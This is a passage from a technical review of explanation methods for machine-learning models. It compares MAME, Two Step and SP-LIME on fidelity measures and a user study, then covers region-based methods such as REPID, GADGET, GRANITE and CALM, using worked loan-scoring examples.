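| Auto MPG | 392 | 7 | A car's miles per gallon |
| Retention | 1,200 | 8 | Whether an employee will leave (artificial data) |
| HELOC | 1,000 | 22 | Whether a borrower will repay a home-equity credit line |
| Waveform | 5,000 | 21 | Which of three types a noisy wave belongs to |
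| ATIS | 5,871 | 128 | What an airline customer is asking about |

For each dataset, the team trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 to 500 decision trees, and a neural network with three or four hidden layers. That gave ten comparisons. When the black box was a classifier, the team explained its predicted probability for one class, such as repayment. The results are averages over five splits into training and test data, except for ATIS, which has a fixed test set.

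A test case has no explanation of its own, so at each level of the tree, MAME and Two Step assign it the explanation of the nearest training case, and SP-LIME assigns it the explanation of the nearest selected case.

### Infidelity depends on the baseline

The main measure was infidelity, where lower is better:

$$\text{infidelity}(x)=\Bigl((x-x_0)^{\top}\theta(x)-\bigl(f(x)-f(x_0)\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

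Here *x* is the test case, θ(*x*) is its explanation, and *x*₀ is a fixed comparison point called the baseline. The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts when the input moves from the baseline to *x*, and the second is the actual change. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues set the baseline to zero for every numerical feature and to the rarest category for every other feature.

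This is the simplest case of a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Their version averages the squared error over many random changes *I* to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\theta(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Yeh and colleagues also proved that, with a single fixed baseline, any explanation gets a perfect score if its contributions add up to the right total, however it divides that total among the features.

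The refused loan applicant shows how much this can matter. This employee has an income of 40, six years in the job, a debt of 20 and a score of 42. An employee with zero income, years in the job and debt scores 30, so the change to explain is 12. The true weights give 20 for income, 12 for years and −20 for debt, which add up to 12. A single weight of +0.6 on debt also gives 12, although debt actually lowers this applicant's score. If the baseline is instead an employee with average values, who scores 52, the applicant differs only in having 10 more debt, and the change to explain is −10.

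| Explanation | Infidelity, baseline of zero | Infidelity, baseline of averages |
|---|---|---|
| True weights for income, years and debt | 0 | 0 |
| Debt −1, nothing else | 1,024 | 0 |
| Debt +0.6, nothing else | 0 | 256 |

Changing the baseline reverses the order of the last two explanations. The problem is smaller when many cases share one explanation, because the same weights must give the right total for every case. For example, if the applicant had no debt, the change to explain would be 32, and the weight of +0.6 would predict no change. Infidelity is therefore a better test of group explanations than of local ones, but it still depends on the baseline.

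Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same kind of dependence in a related test for images, which replaces the pixels that an explanation marks as important and measures how fast the model's output falls. The ranking of more than 15 explanation methods changed greatly with the type of replacement. Picard and colleagues also proved that even for a linear model, setting pixels to zero and adding random noise favour different methods. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues used only one baseline, so their ranking of MAME, Two Step and SP-LIME might change with another.

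### Generalized fidelity

The supplement adds a second measure that needs no baseline. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues call it generalized fidelity, and it is the explained variance, or *R*², on unseen cases:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2}{\sum_x\bigl(f(x)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here *f̂*(*x*) is the explanation's prediction for test case *x*, and *f̄* is the black box's average output. A perfect explanation scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

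The table gives both measures, with the best result in bold.

| Dataset and model | Infidelity: SP-LIME | Two Step | MAME | Generalized fidelity: SP-LIME | Two Step | MAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, forest | 38.91 | **37.02** | 37.2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | **0.93** |
| Retention, forest | 0.29 | 0.14 | **0.12** | 0.22 | **0.49** | 0.48 |
| HELOC, forest | **0.05** | 0.06 | 0.06 | **0.63** | 0.43 | 0.55 |
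| Waveform, forest | 0.63 | 0.62 | **0.60** | **0.65** | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| ATIS, forest | 0.19 | **0.17** | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.63 | **0.69** |
| Auto MPG, network | 593.86 | 493.33 | **491.06** | 0.75 | **0.84** | 0.83 |
| Retention, network | 0.36 | 0.18 | **0.16** | 0.25 | **0.41** | 0.40 |
| HELOC, network | 0.14 | 0.11 | **0.10** | 0.19 | 0.21 | **0.25** |
| Waveform, network | **0.19** | 0.20 | **0.19** | 0.36 | 0.32 | **0.41** |
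| ATIS, network | 0.37 | 0.14 | **0.12** | 0.43 | 0.63 | **0.67** |

The generalized fidelity averages count negative values as zero, which raises SP-LIME's scores. Counting them in full lowers its score for the Retention forest from 0.22 to −0.03.

### MAME's lead over Two Step is small

MAME had the lowest infidelity in seven of the ten comparisons. These included all five for neural networks, counting a tie with SP-LIME on the Waveform network, but only two of the five for random forests. On generalized fidelity, MAME came first in five of the ten comparisons and second in the rest.

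Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also averaged the percentage improvements over the five datasets:

| MAME's average improvement | Infidelity, forests | Infidelity, networks | Generalized fidelity, forests | Generalized fidelity, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over SP-LIME | 11% | 34% | 27% | 34% |
| Over Two Step | 2% | 8% | 14% | 10% |

For random forests, both infidelity gains depend on the artificial Retention data. On the other four datasets, MAME's infidelity is on average about 1% higher than either competitor's, judging by the rounded figures. The gains over Two Step on neural networks are more consistent, with MAME ahead on all five datasets. The paper by Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues reports only averages, not the variation between the five splits, so it is hard to know whether a difference such as 0.16 against 0.18 is due to chance. One NeurIPS reviewer thought that Two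 Step already did a very good job and that MAME added little.

An earlier preprint by Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues may explain the contrast between forests and networks. They suggest that picking a varied set of local explanations is enough when the model is fairly simple and all its features are numerical. The published results fit this idea, since SP-LIME has the best generalized fidelity on the HELOC and Waveform forests, and both datasets have only numerical features.

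The two measures give different winners in six of the ten comparisons, and MAME wins on both only for the HELOC, Waveform and ATIS networks. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) say in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts between measures are common. They show that infidelity and two other popular measures can each rank the same two explanations of a prediction in opposite orders. They argue that no measure is neutral and that anyone who chooses one should justify it by the explanation's purpose. By that standard, generalized fidelity suits a reader who wants to predict the model's output, and infidelity suits one who wants to know the effect of a change, if the change is realistic.

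The change in the MAME tests was probably unrealistic. On the Auto MPG network, an infidelity of 491 corresponds to a typical error of 22 miles per gallon, yet the same method reproduced 83% of the variance in the network's predictions. If the features were in their original units, the baseline was a car with no weight and no horsepower. The training data contained no such car, so the network's output for it could be almost anything.

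On the Waveform forest, MAME had the best infidelity, 0.60, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.77 in a probability. An explanation with every weight at zero would predict no change, so its infidelity could not exceed 1 and might be lower than 0.60, depending on the model's output at the baseline. The paper does not include this comparison.

MAME saved time. On ATIS it took about two hours, compared with three for Two Step and 48 for SP-LIME. On the three smallest datasets, every method finished in about ten minutes or less. However, the team ran SP-LIME for a wide range of set sizes, which would be unnecessary for someone who wanted only four explanations.

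### What the averages over levels hide

Each infidelity figure for MAME and Two Step is an average over all levels of the tree, while SP-LIME's is an average over every possible number of selected explanations, from one to the whole training set. A person would probably read a level with four or perhaps ten groups, but most levels in a large tree have far more.

Suppose a tree has 100 levels, and two methods both have an infidelity of 0.15 at 99 of them. At the level with four groups, one method has an infidelity of 0.10 and the other 0.20. Their averages are 0.1495 and 0.1505, which differ by less than 1%, although the first method has half the infidelity of the second at the only level anyone reads. A method can also have a clearly better average without being any better at four groups.

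The preprint plots generalized fidelity against the number of groups, using a single split of the data. For neural networks, MAME did better than both competitors with few groups on the four classification datasets, and about as well as Two Step on Auto MPG. For random forests, it again did better than both with few groups on ATIS and Retention, but results were mixed on the other three datasets. MAME's advantage over Two Step may therefore be larger than 8% for neural networks at the levels people would use. The published paper has no comparable figures for infidelity.

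Averages over cases can hide errors too. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with a method that forces each explanation to match the model's output for the case it explains. LIME was more faithful on average over the inputs around a case. But LIME's error was larger on the inputs that share the feature values highlighted in its explanation, which are the inputs a reader has in mind. The median ratio of LIME's error to the other method's was 1.3, and on a credit-approval dataset LIME's error was six times as large. MAME's leaves are LIME explanations, so they may have the same weakness.

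### Agreement with the model's own feature importances

A random forest can report how much it relies on each feature overall. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues compared these importances with those implied by the explanations, using SP-LIME's importance formula extended to every level of the tree:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{l}\bigl|\theta_{ij}^{(k)}\bigr|}$$

where θᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the weight of feature *j* for case *i* at level *k*, and *l* is the number of levels. The result is a correlation, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

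| Correlation | LIME | Two Step | MAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Retention | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| HELOC | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Waveform | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| ATIS | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

MAME is first or joint first on three datasets, but Two Step has the higher average, at 0.854 against 0.842. Plain LIME, which uses no groups, averages 0.830. The measure is a poor test of the groups because it drops the signs of the weights and adds them up across all cases and levels, so a tree that put every case in the wrong group could still get a high score.

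### A later test of a similar idea

MAME's main claim is that fitting explanations and groups together works better than clustering finished explanations. The closest later test of this idea is CohEx, which recalculates local explanations inside each group. Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with a version that used the same clustering algorithm but calculated the explanations only once, and they did not include MAME in the comparison.

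With four groups, recalculating brought the explanations closer to their group's average in all three tasks. On hourly bicycle rentals, the average squared distance fell from 0.48 to 0.32. This supports the idea behind MAME only indirectly, because the measure compares explanations with one another, not with the model's outputs. The rental test also used Shapley values, which add up to the gap between a prediction and the average prediction for the comparison cases. That gap is usually smaller within a group of similar cases, so the values and the differences between them shrink even if the groups are no better.

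CohEx also produced rather different groups each time it ran. Repeated runs on the rental data scored 44% on a scale where 100% means identical groups and zero means chance agreement. REPID, which splits the data with a tree, scored 100%. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues report no similar test for MAME, although its groups depend on the random copies that LIME draws.

### Thirty data scientists predict a loan model

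For the user study, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues recruited 30 data scientists from three technology companies, none of them experts in lending. They randomly assigned ten participants each to MAME, Two Step and SP-LIME, without telling participants which method they were using. The black box was a random forest of 100 trees that predicted repayment on the HELOC data.

Each method summarised the model using four groups of applicants, and all participants assigned to a method saw the same chart of its groups. For the most important features, the chart showed each group's average value as a number and the average contribution to the prediction as a colour. It also gave each group's average predicted probability of repayment. Participants then saw ten loan applications, one at a time. For each, they chose the group the applicant was most like and estimated the probability the model had predicted.

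| Result | MAME | SP-LIME | Two Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the guessed probability | 0.033 | 0.110 | 0.109 |
| Correct group choices out of 10 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The differences between MAME and each competitor are statistically significant. The typical error was about 18 percentage points with MAME and 33 with the others. Someone who ignored the chart and always answered 50% would have a mean squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, if the model's predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MAME's users did much better than that, while users of the other two methods did worse.

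Users choosing one of four groups at random would be right 25% of the time. SP-LIME's users did barely better than this, and Two Step's users did far worse, choosing correctly about 7% of the time. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that MAME's groups were more accurate and more uniform, but this doesn't explain why Two Step's users scored below chance. A chart of vague, mixed groups should lead to random choices, so something in the Two Step chart misled people.

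One possible cause is that the researchers determined the correct answer by comparing the applicant's feature contributions with those of each group, but participants could see only the applicant's feature values. In the loan model from earlier, suppose a chart shows one group with an average debt of 20 and a contribution of +20, and another with an average debt of 5 and a contribution of −5. For an employee with a debt of 20, the contribution is −20, so the correct answer is the second group, even though the debt matches the first group's average. Participants who sensibly matched the values would get every such question wrong.

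MAME's lead looks larger than it would against a good alternative, because the study compares it with two charts that were little or no help. SP-LIME is also an awkward comparison because it selects individual cases and was not designed to form groups. The two results are not independent either. Each chart gives a typical probability for every group, so a participant who chooses the wrong group is likely to guess the wrong probability too.

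The study is also weaker evidence about the methods than its thirty participants might suggest, because they saw only three charts, all for one model and one dataset. If Two Step happened to produce an unusually confusing set of groups, all ten participants who saw its chart would have had the same problem. A stronger design would use several datasets, or several trees from each method.

Higher fidelity does not obviously explain MAME's success either. On the HELOC random forest, SP-LIME did better than MAME on both fidelity measures. Those results are averages over many different group counts, though, and MAME may have been better with four groups. People may also have found MAME's groups easier to tell apart, which neither measure captures.

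### Group explanations against single-case explanations

No participants in the MAME study saw only local explanations, only a global explanation, or no explanation. The study therefore cannot show that group explanations help people more than any of these.

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) did make one such comparison, with 207 participants. The idea came from dairy farmers, who had said that a shared explanation for several sick cows would tell them more about patterns of illness in the herd. The model in the experiment predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the explanations were counterfactual. Some participants saw a different change for each person, such as 50 hours of work a week for one and 62 for another. Others saw the same target, such as 50 hours, for five similar people. A third set also received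 a hint that each person belonged to a group. All participants studied 40 cases with explanations, then predicted the model's output for 40 new cases without explanations.

Warren and colleagues report "modest but definite improvements" in understanding from the group explanations. Their experiment is better evidence for grouping than the MAME study because its three versions differed only in their explanations. But participants still read one explanation per case, so the experiment tested whether consistent explanations are easier to learn from. It did not test whether four group explanations can replace hundreds of local ones, which is the main practical argument for MAME. No user study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested this.

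### What an expert saw in the oil pumps

The third test used the pump failure data, which covered four years, seven types of pump and fourteen manufacturers. A seven-layer neural network predicted the probability of "reservoir" failure, the hardest type of failure to identify.

In the first part, MAME used its default chain and had no information from the expert, but the team chose a level with four groups because the expert knew of four main groups of manufacturers. Two of the four groups seemed meaningful to the expert, because one came from two manufacturers known for better pumps and the other from mediocre ones. The expert said this increased their trust in the model.

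Predicted risk alone could explain this result, because the default chain always produces bands of similar predictions. If pumps from the better manufacturers have different predicted risks from the rest, sorting all the pumps by risk and cutting the list into four would also tend to separate the manufacturers. The team did not report a comparison with this simpler method, so the result does not show that the explanations contributed to the grouping.

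In the second part, the expert specified which pumps should have similar explanations, and the team added 2,155 links between them to the prior graphs of both MAME and Two Step. According to the published paper, each of MAME's four groups was completely uniform and matched the expert's knowledge, while Two Step's were mixed. The preprint, however, describes two of MAME's four groups as small and mixed.

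Recovering these groups is weak evidence for MAME because the links connected pumps from similar manufacturers, and a method that receives such links should put those pumps in the same group. Still, the expert's 2,155 links could not have produced the four groups alone, since joining the 3,750 training cases into four groups takes at least 3,746 links. Two Step also failed with the same information, which counts in MAME's favour. A more convincing test would give MAME the links for half of the pumps and check whether the other half joined the right manufacturers.

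The expert drew some practical insights from the explanations of the two larger groups. One group was mainly pumps that had stopped producing. High speed, production and casing pressure mattered most for their predicted failures, which fitted a practice of running some pumps hard until they break. The other group contained working pumps, and the expert thought lower torque could delay their failure. These interpretations are plausible, but nobody tested them on the wells.

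### Neat groups can earn trust they do not deserve

The expert trusted the model more after the first part of the pump study and trusted MAME's explanations more after the second. The expert never saw a tree built from a wrong prior graph, so it is unknown whether the expert would have trusted one as much. One NeurIPS reviewer feared that uniform groups could mislead users when the graph behind them was wrong.

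*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of image classifiers, suggests that the worry is reasonable. Algorithms grouped images on which a classifier seemed to do badly, and people described what they thought each group had in common. Some groups looked coherent, with many images that matched the description, but this did not predict whether the classifier really did badly on images of that kind. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same group.

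The images were grouped by the model's errors rather than by explanations, so the result may not fully apply to MAME. But the expert judged the pumps in a similar way, by recognising a familiar category in a group. The team could have tested whether the model treats the manufacturers differently by checking how well the group's explanation predicted the model's output for new pumps from each manufacturer.

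## Splitting the input space into regions where the model behaves simply

MAME builds groups from the bottom up by merging single cases, but a decision tree can build them from the top down. The tree starts with all the cases, divides them by a condition on one feature, such as "employee" or "income above 45", and keeps dividing until one simple explanation holds inside each part. Each group is a region of the input space, described by the conditions that define it.

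### One split by hand

Suppose that the bank wants to know how debt affects the scores of six applicants, all with six years in the job. Setting each applicant's debt to 0, 10 and 20 gives these ICE curves:

| Applicant | Income | Score at debt 0, 10, 20 | Centred curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 20 | 52, 42, 32 | +10, 0, −10 |
| Self-employed | 30 | 57, 67, 77 | −10, 0, +10 |
| Employee | 40 | 62, 52, 42 | +10, 0, −10 |
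| Self-employed | 50 | 67, 77, 87 | −10, 0, +10 |
| Employee | 60 | 72, 62, 52 | +10, 0, −10 |
| Self-employed | 70 | 77, 87, 97 | −10, 0, +10 |

Centring a curve means subtracting its average from every point. This removes differences in height and leaves only the shape, which is what matters for the effect of debt.

The next step is to measure how far the centred curves spread around their average, using the sum of squared distances. The average over all six applicants is 0 at every point, so each curve contributes 10² + 0² + 10² = 200, and the total is 1,200.

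Now try dividing the applicants at an income of 45. The lower group has two employees and one self-employed applicant, and its average curve is +3.3, 0, −3.3. Each employee is 6.7 points from that average at both ends and the self-employed applicant is 13.3 points away, which adds up to 533. The upper group is the mirror image, so the split leaves a spread of 1,067. The other possible splits give:

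| Split | Spread in first group | Spread in second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at 25 | 0 | 960 | 960 |
| Income at 35 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Income at 45 | 533 | 533 | 1,067 |
| Income at 55 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Income at 65 | 960 | 0 | 960 |
| Status | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Status wins, and nothing remains to split. A partial dependence plot for each group now describes every member exactly.

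### REPID: one tree for one feature

*REPID* turns this procedure into an algorithm. To measure spread, it applies the heterogeneity *H*(*v*) from earlier to the centred curves, summing over cases instead of averaging, and then sums the results over all values *v* on the curves. The algorithm tries every threshold on every other feature, keeps the best split, and repeats inside each part. *REPID* also proves that the spread depends only on interactions with the feature being explained. The share of the original spread that a split removes therefore measures how strongly the splitting feature interacts with the feature being explained.

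They tested this on artificial data with a known answer:

$$f=0.2X_1-8X_2+8X_2\,[X_1>0]+16X_2\,[X_3=0]+\text{noise}$$

A square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the slope of *X*₂ is 16, 8, 0 or −8. They trained a random forest on 500 cases and used REPID to analyze the effect of *X*₂. REPID split first on *X*₃, which removed 83.5% of the spread, and then on *X*₁ in both halves, which removed another 14%. In the formula, *X*₃ accounts for 80% of the variation in slope and *X*₁ for 20%. REPID therefore ranked the two features correctly, and the percentages presumably differ because of the forest's errors.

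An older measure of interaction, the H-statistic, compares the interaction between two features with their joint effect, so even a weak interaction scores highly if the features have little effect separately. In one simulation, the H-statistic gave two interactions scores close to 1 although one was twice as strong as the other, while REPID ranked them correctly.

On real data, more of the variation remains within the regions. For a forest predicting survival on the Titanic, REPID explained the effect of age with splits on sex, ticket class and fare, among others. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply from birth until age 20 or 30. For women with expensive tickets, it stayed high at every age. The splits removed 64% of the variation in the age effect, leaving over a third within the regions.

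Searching one split at a time can also miss an interaction entirely. Take *f* = *X*₁*X*₂*X*₃, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The slope of *X*₁ is +1 when the other two have the same sign and −1 when they differ. Splitting on *X*₂ or *X*₃ alone leaves an equal mixture of both slopes in each half. Neither split reduces the spread, so REPID's search finds no useful first split, even though two levels of splits would separate the slopes perfectly.

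### GADGET and FD-Trees: one tree for all features

REPID grows a separate tree for each feature. In the loan model, the tree for debt splits on status. The tree for status splits on debt, because being self-employed is worth more points when the debt is larger. A reader interested in several features has to keep track of several sets of regions.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) proposed GADGET in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. It grows one tree for a chosen set of features by adding up their spreads. For the loan model, a single split on status is enough, because within each region status is constant and every other feature has a fixed slope.

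ICE and PDP curves can rely on combinations of feature values that never occur, but GADGET also works with other curves. Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce this problem by changing each case's feature value only slightly. They divide the feature's range into intervals and calculate the average change in prediction across each interval, using only the cases already in it. Adding up these averages gives the curve. GADGET can use ALE or plots of SHAP values against feature values because both separate into a feature's own effect and its interactions, which is the only property the method's proofs require.

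Another group developed a similar tree while working on a different problem, that explanation methods often contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such contradictions in their daily work. There is usually no known right answer to show which explanation is correct.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, showed that many explanation methods disagree because they treat interactions between features differently. Their FD-Tree divides the inputs into regions where the model is approximately additive, meaning close to a sum of one-feature effects. They recommend reporting the tree along with the explanations for its regions. Their contribution beyond GADGET was to split the inputs for the purpose of making explanation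 methods agree.

### GRANITE: choosing regions where methods agree

GRANITE, which Herbinger and colleagues presented in 2026, extends this idea to a second source of disagreement, dependence between features. It describes an explanation method by three choices:

- **Filling in unknown features.** A method can use fixed values, values drawn from all cases (marginal), or values drawn from cases that resemble the one being explained (conditional).
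- **What to explain.** This can be one prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the model's accuracy.
- **Credit for interactions.** A feature can get none of an interaction it takes part in (a pure effect), an equal share (partial) or all of it (full).

Two methods that explain the same thing can disagree only through the way they fill in features or credit interactions. For the refused loan applicant, with marginal filling, the effects are:

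| Effect on the score | Pure (PDP) | Partial (Shapley) | Full (ICE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, among all applicants | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Status, among all applicants | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| Debt, among employees | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Status, among employees | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRANITE measures the disagreement between methods 1 and 2 in a region Ω as

$$\mathcal R_\Omega=\mathbb E_{x\in\Omega}\Bigl[\sum_i \ell\bigl(\phi_1(i)-\phi_2(i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

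where φ₁(*i*) and φ₂(*i*) are the effects that the two methods give feature *i*, and ℓ is a cost such as the square. For this applicant, ICE and PDP differ by 10 points on debt and 10 on status, so the disagreement is 10² + 10² = 200. Among employees it is zero.

Three theorems show where the disagreement comes from. The first, an earlier result, shows that methods which credit interactions differently disagree only because of the interactions, and it gives the weight each method uses. An interaction has a weight of 0 in a pure effect and 1 in a full effect. In the Shapley value, its weight is one half if it involves two features and one third if it involves three. A split that brings ICE and PDP closer together therefore also brings SHAP closer to both.

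The second theorem connects local and global explanations. If the features are independent, the average squared gap between full and pure local effects equals the gap between two global measures of a feature's importance, one with its interactions and one without. Reducing either gap therefore reduces the other. If the features are dependent, the two gaps can differ, and reducing one may produce different regions than reducing the other.

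The third theorem covers methods that differ only in how they fill in unknown features. Dependence between features causes all of the differences in their explanations, so the explanations match in regions where the features are independent.

Before GRANITE, Christoph Molnar and others had already used splits to weaken dependence between features, in a method called transformation trees. Herbinger and colleagues write that the method takes one feature at a time and looks for regions where its distribution no longer depends on the other features. Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when a feature's values are shuffled, either among all cases (the ordinary version) or only among similar ones (the conditional version). Splitting the data into these regions brings the two results closer together.

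### The algorithm and its cost

GRANITE uses full and pure effects because they are the cheapest to calculate:

1. For each feature, fill a table with the model's outputs when that feature's value comes from one case and all the other values come from another. With *N* cases, each table has *N* × *N* entries.
2. Divide each feature's range into 40 bins and treat the edges as possible splits.
3. Use the stored tables to calculate the disagreement on both sides of each split, and keep the split with the lowest total.
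4. Repeat inside each part until the tree reaches its maximum depth, a part has fewer than 40 cases, or its disagreement is already small.
5. Work back up the tree and undo any split that reduced the disagreement by less than a fixed penalty for each extra region.

After step 1 the black box needs no further queries. For *d* features and *B* bins, the search takes time proportional to

$$2^{\text{depth}}\,d^2N^2B$$

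In tests on artificial models, filling the tables for 1,000 cases and 30 features took under ten seconds. Memory use grows with *dN*². At eight bytes per number, the tables for ten features and 1,000 cases take up about 80 megabytes, but those for the full bicycle-rental dataset, with over 17,000 cases, would take up about 24 gigabytes. Herbinger and colleagues therefore fit the tree on a sample of 1,000 to 2,000 cases.

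Summing the disagreement over all features helps with the interaction that REPID missed. For *f* = *X*₁*X*₂*X*₃, full and pure effects differ by 1 for every feature, so the total is 3. After a split on *X*₂, that feature is constant in each half, so only *X*₁ and *X*₃ still contribute. The average total falls to 2, which lets the algorithm detect that the first split is useful.

The published formula for the total may be flawed. It adds up the disagreement of all the regions, and if each figure is an average within its region, as the notation suggests, small regions count as much as large ones. Two equal halves with a disagreement of 10 in each would then have a worse total (20) than a split that leaves 0 in 2% of the cases and 15 in the other 98% (15). REPID avoids this because it sums over cases.

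### Bicycle rentals

Herbinger and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features describing the time and weather. Its typical error was 43 rentals, compared with a standard deviation of 181 in the hourly counts.

When applied to ICE and PDP, GRANITE found three regions, defined by the hour and whether it was a working day. VINE had already separated working days, with their rush-hour peaks, from weekends and holidays. GRANITE also showed that all the curves are flat early on working-day mornings, so nothing, including the weather, makes much difference then.

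A separate test measured the disagreement left at each tree depth. The authors chose the regions on training data, measured the disagreement on test data and averaged over five random seeds. For the gradient boosting model, the percentages of the original disagreement were:

| Methods compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PDP | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
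| PDP and M-plot | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Ordinary and conditional permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

An M-plot shows the average prediction for cases that actually have a given feature value, so it accounts for dependence between features. Results were similar for a neural network and a random forest, with 3% and 4% of the disagreement between ICE and PDP remaining at depth 3.

The 4% figure comes from a tree of depth 3, which can have eight regions, not from the three regions described above. The authors also used a smaller penalty on extra regions for this test. With ten features, eight regions mean up to 80 curves. Using only two regions leaves 30% of the disagreement.

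### Does agreement show that an explanation is correct?

The table reports the quantity that GRANITE minimises, so it shows that the search works on new cases. The explanations may also be more accurate, but that depends on which methods agree.

For ICE and PDP, agreement is evidence of fidelity when the features are independent within a region. By the second theorem, the squared disagreement then counts the variance of each two-feature interaction twice and of each three-feature interaction three times. An explanation that adds up one-feature effects misses only these interactions, and the variance it misses counts each of them once. That variance is therefore at most half the squared disagreement, and if the disagreement is zero, the explanation reproduces the model exactly.

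In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad extend this reasoning to the measures used to compare explanations. They combine features into groups, such as patches of pixels in an image, and prove that interactions between the groups cause disagreement among explanation methods and among faithfulness measures. Without these interactions, one explanation is best on every measure, which would remove conflicts like the one between infidelity and generalized fidelity in the MAME tests.

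The guarantee weakens when features depend on one another. ICE curves and PDPs are computed from the same altered cases, including impossible ones such as a July day in spring. They can match perfectly on those cases and still misrepresent how the model behaves on real ones. Comparing a PDP with an M-plot, but not with ICE curves, can reveal this error.

Methods can also agree without explaining anything. If every region contained a single case, no feature would vary within a region, so every method would give every feature an effect of zero. GRANITE's minimum region size and its penalty on extra regions prevent this extreme, but a milder version appears in the bicycle results. Over the whole dataset, ordinary permutation importance ranked "working day" second, while the conditional version gave it no importance. Both results are right, because the model relies on that feature but could have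 got the same information from the day of the week and the holiday calendar together. Inside GRANITE's regions, both methods give "working day" an importance of zero, because the tree has already split on it.

Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature still matters, since splitting on it changes the model's behaviour. A reader who saw only the importance scores for each region would conclude that it doesn't matter. Because the tree is part of the explanation, there is good reason to report it, as Laberge and colleagues advise.

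The original disagreement in this example was useful because it revealed that several features carried the same information. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that researchers have used disagreement as a starting point for auditing a model. It also warns that someone who wants to defend an unfair decision can pick whichever explanation looks best. This is harder to do in regions where the methods agree.

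None of this shows whether the model is right about the world. *XALIGN* (2026) compared two versions of SHAP with LIME on German credit data and found similar patterns for features such as loan size and duration. It concludes that such agreement makes a pattern less likely to be an artefact of one method, but does not prove that the relationship is correct or causal. The claim about artefacts also needs some caution, because SHAP and LIME share many assumptions.

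### Gradual effects need many regions

Regions work best when the model's behaviour changes abruptly, as it does between employees and the self-employed. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that gradual changes may require many regions. Take *f* = *X*₁*X*₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of *X*₁ equals *X*₂ and changes continuously, so no finite number of regions removes the disagreement completely. Splitting *X*₂ into *K* equal ranges leaves 1/*K*² of it:

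| Equal ranges of *X*₂ | Disagreement left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 1.6% |

Four regions are manageable, but if the model contains three separate interactions of this kind and each needs four ranges, one shared tree needs 4³ = 64 regions.

GRANITE can reduce the number of regions by keeping interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and removing only those among three or more. On the bicycle data, it then splits only on "working day" and shows the joint effect of hour and temperature as a surface for each type of day. On a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, it needed four regions instead of eight. The joint effect of one pair of angles in one region was the opposite of its effect in another. Each region's explanation is harder to read, though, because a surface takes more effort than a curve.

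### CALM: using the regions to make predictions

If a few curves per region reproduce a black box closely, it may be possible to use the curves instead of the black box. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* builds such a model, called a conditionally additive local model (CALM). For numerical outcomes, its prediction is

$$\hat y=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i^{(r_i)}(x_i)$$

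where β₀ is a constant and *r*ᵢ is the region that selects the curve for feature *i*. The other features determine that region. For the loan model, debt would have a falling curve for employees and a rising one for the self-employed, while income and years in the job would need one curve each.

CALM goes back to growing a separate tree for each feature, as REPID does, so a feature without interactions keeps a single curve however often the others split. It first trains a black box, then uses it to find the regions. By default, each tree has at most two levels, and a split must reduce the typical deviation between curves by at least 5%. An interaction can produce two redundant trees, such as one that splits debt on status and another that splits status on debt. CALM therefore adds trees one at a time and stops when the next would explain less than one additional percentage point of the black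 box's variance. It then fits the curves to the real outcomes instead of the black box's predictions, so it need not copy all of the black box's errors.

On the bicycle data, a standard additive model with one curve per feature had a typical error of 100 rentals. CALM reduced this to 62, compared with 55 for a model that adds surfaces for pairs of features and 39 for the black box. Across 24 datasets, CALM was more accurate than the additive model on 11 and level on the other 13. It was more accurate than the model with surfaces on one, level on 12 and less accurate on 11. Where the black box beat the additive model, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap, so replacing the black box with CALM still noticeably reduces accuracy.

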